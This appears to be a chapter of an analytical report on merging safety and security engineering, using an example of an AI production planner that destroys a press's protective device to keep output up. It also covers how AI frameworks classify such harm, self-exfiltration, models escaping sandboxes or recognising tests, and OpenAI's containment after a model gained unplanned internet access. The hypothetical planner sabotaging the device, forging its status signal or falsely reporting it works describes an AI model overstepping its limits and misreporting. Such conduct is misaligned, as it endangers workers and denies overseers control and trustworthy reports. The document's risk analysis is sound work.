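Tree diagrams handle such combinations better. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. An *attack tree* does the same for the steps of an attack. Kolb and colleagues point out that OR gates follow different arithmetic in the two kinds of tree, which makes the trees harder to combine than they look.

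Suppose a device can fail in a given year through wear, with probability 0.02, or through a power fault, with probability 0.03. If the two are independent, a fault tree gives

0.02 + 0.03 − 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0494

Suppose an attacker can choose between two routes with those same chances of success. An attack tree uses the larger chance, 0.03, because the attacker will choose the better route. An engineer who mixes faults and attacks under one gate has to decide which rule applies.

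The definitions of the causes also matter. In *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019), the lowest events are either component failures or steps by an "outside attacker". The relay and the intruder fit these definitions, but the technician is not an outsider and the planner's act is not a component failure.

In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) built SAFT-GT, a set of tools that partly automates the creation of such trees. They tested it on a drone that could crash into a person. Engineers drew the fault trees. The tools then searched about 272,400 entries in a public database of software flaws, found 77 flaws in software connected to the hazards, and added the matching attacks to the trees.

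For the likelihood of an attack, the tools use a public score p, the estimated probability that somebody will exploit a flaw. They assume that the probability reaches p after 30 days and that the rate is constant:

λ = −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30 days

If p is 5 per cent, λ is about 0.0017 a day, or an average wait of 585 days. This treats the attacker much like a relay that wears out. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to combine random failures with deliberate attacks, and they recommend using the results only to compare versions of the same system.

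The process took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the database. Seven experts, all researchers, then assessed the approach at a workshop. Six considered it relevant overall, but only one rated it applicable overall, and the other six were neutral. They answered the questions about applicability before hearing how the tools combine the trees, which may partly explain their caution. Later, five of the seven were also neutral on whether combining the trees was relevant in practice. Pekaric and colleagues say the study confirms the approach's practical applicability, which seems an overstatement given these answers.

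### STPA-Sec on the protective device

The methods so far begin with causes or threats, or work back to them early. STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, starts from the loss and treats safety as a matter of control. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and she and William Young extended it to security as STPA-Sec. On the press, the analysis would go as follows:

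1. *Loss.* A worker's hand is crushed.
2. *Hazardous state.* The ram moves while a hand is under it.
3. *Constraint.* The ram must not move while a hand is under it.
4. *Control structure.* The team draws a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The sensor informs the device, and the device can cut the power. The technician and the planner can send commands to the device.
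5. *Unsafe control actions.* The team asks how each command could lead to the hazardous state or another loss.
6. *Scenarios.* Only now does the team ask why an unsafe action might occur, including whether somebody might cause it deliberately.

In the fifth step, the team considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example on the press |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The device doesn't cut the power when a worker reaches under the ram |
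| Given when it does harm | It cuts the power while the press is holding up a heavy part, which falls |
| Given at the wrong time | It cuts the power after the ram has reached the hand |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It restores the power before the worker has moved away |

All five causes of the lost device lead to the first of these. They differ only in the sixth step:

| Cause | Unsafe control action | Scenario | Possible countermeasure |
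|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | The device doesn't cut the power | The relay's contacts have welded | A second relay and regular tests of both |
| Coding error | The device doesn't cut the power | The program is inactive after a restart | No power to the press until the device reports that it is working |
| Intruder | The device doesn't cut the power | Someone has disabled it over the network | No remote command can disable the device |
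| Insider | The device doesn't cut the power | A technician has disabled it | Two people must approve any change |
| AI planner | The device doesn't cut the power | The planner has destroyed it to keep up output | The planner loses its access to the device |

The team doesn't have to decide whether a program can act deliberately, a question that left the planner without a clear risk value under ISO/SAE 21434. The planner is in the control structure because it can send commands, so the team has to examine those commands even if nobody suspects the planner of having a dangerous goal. One unsafe control action would be "the planner sends the device a damaging command while the press is in use".

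The scenarios can also reveal that the technician and the planner might disable the device for the same reason, its frequent stops. BSI advises companies to look for system behaviour, such as "spurious or excessive tripping", that might lead people to improvise changes. Removing needless stops would weaken the incentive for both of them, but not for an intruder who wants to hurt someone.

### Leveson and Young's argument about intent

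In a 2014 article, Leveson and Young argued that engineers should concentrate on controlling losses, whatever the intent behind them. They described safety as preventing losses from unintentional actions by benevolent actors, and security as preventing losses from intentional actions by malevolent ones. The difference is therefore the actor's intent, which an investigator may never discover. Defenders can decide which states their system must never enter, even though they can't choose who threatens them.

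One example is Stuxnet, which attacked centrifuges that must not spin above a maximum speed. A separate analogue speed gauge would help to enforce that limit whether a programmer had made a mistake or a saboteur had altered the software.

Triton supports their argument. In June, engineers misjudged the cause of the shutdown. In August, nobody could at first rule out a malicious insider, and E&E News's later reconstruction still described the intruders' ultimate goal as unknown. The plant needed protection before anyone could answer these questions. A rule against reprogramming a safety controller during normal operation, enforced with a locked key switch, would have made both a careless mistake by an engineer and tampering by the intruders less likely.

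Critics can reply that an opponent adapts to controls, while accidents don't. Triton supports this too. When Petro Rabigh changed its passwords and added a second login step with codes sent by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists to capture the codes. According to the FBI, they also broke into a file server after the August attack to learn how the plant had responded.

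StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, add that safety analysis assumes honest operators and independent failures. An attacker could make the pumps oscillate and the sensors give false readings at the same time, which a safety analysis would probably not consider. They accept that analysis based on systems theory helps engineers build better systems from the start, but argue that a company also needs to work from the bottom up, dealing with individual vulnerabilities as people discover them.

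This reply shows that a correct constraint is not enough. It doesn't refute Leveson and Young, because the last step of STPA-Sec includes deliberate scenarios. Suppose the press gets power only while the device sends a regular signal that it is working. Destroying the device would then stop production, so the planner would no longer have a reason to destroy it, but would have a reason to forge the signal. A simple pulse would be enough to reveal a worn relay or a coding error, as long as the device checks its own contacts. To protect against the intruder and the planner, the signal needs a secret key that neither can obtain. The constraint is the same for all five causes, but the control must be stronger if something will search for a way round it.

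### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

*If it is not secure, it is not safe*, by StJohn-Green, attributes the slogan to Robin Bloomfield and his team at the British consultancy Adelard, who published it in 2013. In their approach, *security-informed safety*, engineers keep the existing safety argument and examine how an attack could undermine each of its claims. On the press, one claim might be that the two protective channels fail independently, which is false if the same network command can disable both. Menon and Vidalis mention similar cases, in which a security breach removes the separation between critical and non-critical code or disables a backup system.

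StJohn-Green and Wetherill also recommend asking whether an attacker could cause hazardous conditions that the original safety analysis had considered not credible. They give the example of an employee with a grudge who wants a storage tank to overflow. The control system and the safety system would both have to fail, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, but someone with access who knows the equipment could arrange it fairly easily.

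The slogan holds in only one direction, because a perfectly secure press can still be unsafe if a relay wears out. It also doesn't cover all of security, since stealing a customer list rarely puts anyone in physical danger.

Most people who want closer cooperation don't propose merging the disciplines, and they have practical reasons. Hazards change slowly, but the discovery of one software flaw can change the security risk overnight, so StJohn-Green concludes that security assessment has to be continuous. Safety engineers also learn from published accident investigations and failure data, while security engineers often keep a flaw secret until users can install a fix. No one can prove that an attack tree is complete, because it depends on the imagination of the people who drew it. Few engineers have enough expertise in both fields, so StJohn-Green and Wetherill recommend mixed teams.

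Some merged analyses put failures and attacks into one tree without distinguishing them. Kolb and colleagues see an advantage in this, since existing software tools still work and it may not matter whether a failure or an attack caused a disruption. But engineers then can't study the trade-offs between safety and security that merging was meant to address, such as the one at the locked door.

Complete separation also causes problems. StJohn-Green observes that in many organisations safety and security have no common management below the company board, and by the time a conflict reaches the board it is too late to change the design. BSI's guide takes a middle course and suggests ways to connect the disciplines without changing how each one works. Its recommendations include bringing both groups into a project at the same early point and letting each comment on the other's work. The recommendations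 come from the experience of an 11-member panel, and the guide doesn't measure whether companies that follow them have fewer accidents or attacks.

### Evidence that the methods work

Researchers have proposed many methods that combine safety and security but tested few of them thoroughly. Kolb and colleagues began with 4,997 search results, narrowed them to 2,714, and ended with 14 methods based on formal models. Most of the 14 extend fault trees or attack trees. None introduced a new way to represent the interaction between safety and security or to measure the trade-off. Kolb and colleagues call that interaction "still ill-understood".

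The survey lists only one or two applications for each method, such as a pipeline, a chemical plant or a car's cruise control. Such an application shows that people can use the method. To find out whether it works better than separate safety and security analyses, researchers would have to give the same system to teams using each approach and compare the problems they found.

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner ran a similar experiment in 2015, but only for safety. They had 21 students analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system with STPA, fault trees and the failure-mode method on which FMVEA builds. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took the students longer. The result favours looking for unsafe control actions, but it doesn't show how well STPA-Sec anticipates an attacker. Experienced engineers might also have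 done better with the older methods.

In 2025, Simon Mylius also applied STPA to advanced AI, using a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out sensitive information. Other researchers had already sketched a safety argument for that agent, based on monitoring and other controls. Mylius listed unsafe control actions in the same scenario and worked out how some of them might come about. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of existing safeguards. Since the agent was hypothetical, he couldn't test whether the extra causes occur in practice.

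## How AI rules and frameworks classify harm pursued by the system

The committees that wrote the engineering standards mostly weren't thinking about an AI system that destroys a safety device on purpose. People who write rules and frameworks for AI have discussed such systems for years, but they don't agree on how to classify this kind of harm. Some treat it as a safety failure, others treat it as a security threat, and Google DeepMind gives it a separate category.

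The choice affects which team handles the planner and which methods that team uses. Under one set of European commitments, it can also affect how soon the developer must report what happened.

### Misaligned objectives as a safety failure

An AI system is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with what people intended. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) list misaligned objectives, software bugs and specification errors as non-malicious failures and assign them to safety. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

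They separate safety from security because each kind of threat needs its own tools. Their examples match those for the press's speed setting, a checksum against noise and a message authentication code against a forger. Their safety tools include training on human feedback, confidence thresholds and emergency shutdown, while their security tools include access control and input screening.

The planner falls under safety by these definitions. Nobody intended the harm, if "unintended" refers to people's intentions. Security requires an adversary who attacks an AI system, and Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders as adversaries. The planner is none of these, and its target need not be an AI system. Lin and colleagues also put power-seeking AI and advanced systems that pursue misaligned objectives under safety.

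They don't treat an AI that acts deliberately as a separate case, though one of their examples shows why it might need to be one. They note that an emergency shutdown is a safety measure that needs protection from tampering, and they assign that protection to security. In the press example, the planner does the tampering. The safety team would then be responsible for the planner's goal and the security team for the lock on the protective device, and neither team would necessarily know that both were working on the same problem.

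The best argument for calling the planner a safety problem is that its developers can retrain or withdraw it, which a plant can't do with a burglar. Calling the planner an attacker could also let its developer pose as the victim of an attack. But a planner that searches for ways to keep output up is more like the forger than like electrical noise. If tools should match the threat, as Lin and colleagues argue, some of the tools for this safety problem have to come from security. The Google run in which a penalty removed shortcuts from a model's written reasoning suggests that a check can lose its value with no attacker present.

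Classifying AI systems that pursue harm under safety was already common in 2024. Qi and colleagues put "uncontrolled rogue AIs" in that category because the harm falls on the outside world. They also described how American funders had separated safety from security. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded research on defences against attacks.

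The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a consultation from the same year, covered cyber security risks *to* AI. It excluded safety, as well as cyber security risks that "stem from AI", so the planner was outside its scope even if destroying the device counted as a cyberattack. In these documents, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems and had little to do with protecting other things from them. The usage has since become looser. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute still tests models for abilities that could help them escape human control.

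### Loss of control among the malfunctions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. *Malicious use* covers people who use AI to do harm, *malfunctions* are failures of the systems themselves, and *systemic risks*, such as job losses, come from widespread use. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with reliability problems such as invented facts and faulty code.

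*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The accident is a serious reliability problem if the plant manager can switch the planner off afterwards, and a loss of control if the planner has also made itself impossible to switch off. Both are malfunctions, so that classification doesn't depend on whether the planner prevented shutdown.

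The classification of harm does not depend on whether the planner acted on purpose. ISO/PAS 8800 for cars and the AI technology classes behind ISO/IEC TS 22440 also leave out the question of intent.

ISO 26262 treats behaviour as unintended if it departs from the designers' intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies a broader test, under which a system can also be misaligned with the intentions of its users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the planner's developers had secretly wanted it to bypass safety devices, it would be working as designed but still misaligned with almost everyone else's intentions.

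The experts describe two ways in which misalignment can arise, and both make "malfunction" sound reasonable:

- *Goal misspecification.* The goal that people give the system is a poor stand-in for what they want. The planner's developers might have rewarded it for uninterrupted output when they wanted output that was also safe.
- *Goal misgeneralisation.* The system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The planner might similarly have trained only in simulated plants where every stop was a nuisance, and learned that stops are bad.

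The category fits some cases less well. The discussion of loss of control includes people who deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think it desirable. Such a system would belong with malicious use if classified by intent, since it does what somebody wanted. The experts seem to have grouped these cases by their result instead.

They also name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. These resemble means, motive and opportunity in a criminal investigation. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A security engineer would consider the same factors for an employee, although the chapter is about malfunctions.

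Calling the act a malfunction keeps responsibility with the maker, as with a defective relay. But the word also suggests a defect that testing should find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous tendency could go unnoticed until the system is in service.

### Google DeepMind's line between misalignment and mistakes

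*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It describes four areas of risk, which the last column of the table applies to the press.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
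|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A manager orders the planner to disable the device, which its developer forbids |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The planner destroys the device to keep up output |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The world is complex | The planner restarts the device, which stays inactive because of the coding error |
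| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or systems produce the harm together, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | Competing plants speed up until none of them tolerates a device that stops the press |

The areas depend partly on who, if anyone, has bad intent. Shah and colleagues chose them to group risks that call for similar protection, and protection against bad human actors differs a good deal from protection against bad AI actors. A developer can keep dangerous abilities away from a malicious user, for instance by giving access only to customers it has checked. That doesn't help if the AI itself is the problem. The developer's two defences are then to train the system not to pursue misaligned goals and, on the assumption that this training has failed, to limit and monitor what the system can do.

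They argue that mistakes need neither, because without an adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically. They add a few measures specific to AI, such as checking each action before it takes effect and introducing a system in stages. They are confident enough about this to leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, group misaligned objectives with software bugs. The disagreement is therefore about whether methods that work on bugs also work on a system with a goal of its own.

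Shah and colleagues point out that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might persuade a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company, and the developer would then need protections against both misuse and misalignment.

The classification depends on the word "knowingly", which is used in a very broad sense. It covers harm from a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct, and harm from a system that training has led to sincerely believe that a harmful act is good. The planner therefore doesn't have to hide anything to count as misaligned.

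The case could still fall between two areas. The planner knows that it is destroying the device, but it may have learned nothing about the danger the ram poses to workers' hands. Destroying the device would then be misalignment, while the injury might be a mistake. To find out, an investigator could tell a copy of the planner that workers reach under the ram and that its developer forbids any interference with the device. If the copy then leaves the device alone, the original probably made a mistake, but a copy that destroys it anyway is misaligned. The experiment is only useful if the copy doesn't recognise it as a test.

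The broad definition also weakens the case for separating misalignment from mistakes. The stronger reason to separate them is that some systems adapt to whatever blocks them, but the definition also covers systems that don't. An instinctive bias, for example, involves no plan to evade inspection, so ordinary testing may well find it, just as it finds bugs.

A new category also creates an organisational difficulty. Safety and security each have a profession, standards and regulators, but a new category starts with none of these, so the people responsible for it must borrow staff and methods from both. Shah and colleagues openly borrow training methods from AI research and access controls from computer security. Their category does at least make it hard for the safety and security departments to each assume that the other is handling the planner.

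### AI models as insider threats

The clearest case for security comes from the European Union. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives AI developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which could cause large-scale harm.

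The code's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" that have access to an organisation's sensitive resources. Its examples include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) out of secure storage. Under Appendix 4.4, companies that sign the code must protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".

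The definition also includes accidental leaks of a model, so intent can't be the test throughout, even though "hostile" suggests ill will, which would exclude the planner. The insiders have access in common, and the planner has it too. Its act is also sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word.

The protections in Appendix 4.4 are narrower than the definition. Companies must check the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased models, train staff to recognise insider threats, run models in *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments), and check training data for tampering. Of these, only the sandbox restrains a model. The data check might expose somebody who planted a dangerous goal in the planner, but it wouldn't reveal a goal that the planner picked up from data that nobody had tampered with.

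The security commitment as a whole concerns models being stolen, or being released or accessed without authorisation. It protects the developer's premises and does not cover a press in somebody else's factory.

The code's safety provisions also cover harmful acts by models. Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which is loss of control, including losing the ability to direct a model reliably. The suggested safety measures include defences against a model that can undermine other safeguards. A model that copies itself out of the company therefore concerns both the safety and security teams.

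Other writers have also compared AI systems with untrustworthy staff. Shah and colleagues treat the AI as an "untrusted insider" when they design their second line of defence. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* matches what misaligned systems might do to categories of insider risk that apply to government information and property. Sabotage by a model might count as an "intentional cyber threat, or, at best, unintentional cyber threat". An investigator can therefore open a case before anyone has settled what the system meant to do.

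Making security staff responsible for the problem has some advantages. They can already cut off someone's access and read the logs without first proving a motive. Their methods also protect against several causes of harm. Least privilege, for instance, restricts technicians as well as planners.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) looks to personnel security, the branch of security that deals with the risk from an organisation's own staff, for ways to manage the risk from AI systems. It warns against leaving the matter to computer specialists and argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attackers but "cannot be the answer to the problem of AI insiders". Some methods of personnel security carry over. A company can examine a model's training and test results, much as it would check an applicant's past. It is less clear what would replace dismissal or prison as a deterrent.

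A more basic objection is that an employer seldom creates an employee's grudge, whereas the developer's training did create the planner's goal. A team that thinks only of insiders may improve its security controls without asking why training produced a planner that tries to get past them. The code partly avoids this by requiring developers to consider misalignment as a source of risk.

### Five days or fifteen

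Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration and cyberattacks | 5 days |
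| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Suppose the planner runs on a model that the code covers. A crushed hand is serious harm to health, so the developer has 15 days. But if the planner destroyed the device by sending it commands over the network, somebody could call that a cyberattack, a term the code's glossary doesn't define, and the developer would have 5 days.

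Three of the four deadlines depend only on the harm, so the developer needn't decide whether the case is one of safety or security. The deadline for breaches does require that decision, which is awkward because the first report is due before the analysis of root causes. A developer could misjudge the planner, as specialists misjudged the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh, and choose the later deadline in good faith. Since the duty also applies when a developer suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood", reporting within five days would be the cautious choice.

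If the planner destroys the device and nobody gets hurt, the event is probably a *near miss*, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. A near miss can oblige the developer to update the report in which it justifies the model's risks, so the AI Office may still learn of the planner, though later.

### Errors, faults and third parties in the AI Act

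The AI Act itself draws a more traditional line. Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes some AI used for safety in machinery. These systems must be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Separately, they must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change the system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses.

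The second requirement doesn't fit the planner, because it concerns attempts by third parties to alter the AI system. A system isn't a third party to itself, and nobody altered the planner. The first requirement could apply if a goal that the developers never wanted counts as a fault. It would count under the definition by Avižienis and colleagues, in which a fault is whatever people judge to have caused an error. This broader meaning seems better than a reading in which the planner falls outside the first requirement because it pursued its goal without any error or inconsistency. That reading would leave a system's own deliberate act outside both requirements, and it is hard to believe that legislators wanted that.

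Article 15 would also apply to the protective device if the device used an AI camera to detect hands and was itself a high-risk system. The planner would then be an outsider, but one with valid access, and in law a "third party" is normally a person or an organisation. The first requirement again fits better, because it also covers errors and faults that arise when a system interacts with other systems. The camera's maker would have to prepare for a harmful command from the planner in much the same way as for a garbled one.

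All this assumes that the article applies. A program that only schedules work may not be a high-risk system, even if it can reach a device that protects people.

### Does the AI need to have intentions?

None of these classifications requires anyone to decide whether an AI system really has intentions, though they avoid the question in different ways. Lin and colleagues consider only people's intentions, so they classify a failure as non-malicious if no person meant harm, regardless of what happened inside the system.

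The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the capabilities behind loss of control by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and expressly makes no assumption about consciousness. It defines *deception*, for instance, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses an almost identical definition. The Code lists tendencies such as "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks. It also includes "lawlessness", which it measures by the legal duties of a person in a similar position, without suggesting that a model is a person.

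Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew, so outward behaviour can't always settle which one occurred. If a planner reports that a destroyed device is working, it may be repeating an outdated sensor reading or covering up what it did. The report produces a false belief in both cases. Definitions based on behaviour are easier to apply and are enough to show that something is wrong, but an engineer can't use them alone to decide whether to replace the sensor or retrain the planner.

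### Containment and safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited, unplanned internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the measures now in force. OpenAI filed the document under "Safety", but many of the measures would be familiar to a security department.

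During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests the models' alignment and monitors their behaviour. Once customers can use a model, the company protects against both misuse and misalignment. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next.

Containment has become stricter. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which is fast enough to interrupt a long plan but too slow to reliably stop a single command, which was all the planner on the press needed.

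According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI had learned from an earlier incident, in July, that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models. It now monitors all internal uses where a model has tools. EconoTimes calls the July event a security incident in its headline, while OpenAI's own account of its response appears under safety.

Sandboxes may work less well than expected, for the same reason that the failure rate of the press's two channels doesn't predict sabotage. Qi and colleagues point out that even if a failure happens by accident only once in a million times, an attacker may be able to trigger it every time. A model that looks for a way out of its sandbox may be able to do the same.

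The other part of OpenAI's response comes from safety engineering. Aviation and nuclear power have long used *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, states that any frontier training run using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does well, should require structured safety documentation before it continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

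A company that combines the two approaches doesn't rely entirely on evidence that the model is well aligned or on evidence that it can't get out, either of which may be wrong. A safety case also brings the evidence together in one document and requires somebody to decide whether it is good enough, which deals with the problem of two teams each owning half of the planner.

The evidence still has to be reliable even if the model tries to interfere with it, a problem aircraft engineers don't face when they load-test a wing. OpenAI, for example, uses its strongest models to test containment. Such a model may find gaps that human testers would miss, but it may also share the blind spots of the model inside the sandbox, as a monitor can with the agent it watches. If the testing model had a goal of escaping, it would also have a reason to leave a gap unreported. A safety case that relied on these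 tests would need separate grounds for trusting the tester.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control. The September event doesn't appear to meet the report's definition of loss of control, since OpenAI resumed work after 11 days and regaining control was evidently possible. It would still count as a malfunction. Under the EU code, a similar event could be a failed defence against an insider threat.

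OpenAI uses two overlapping frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the AI Act, and its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same act by a model could be catastrophic under only one of them.
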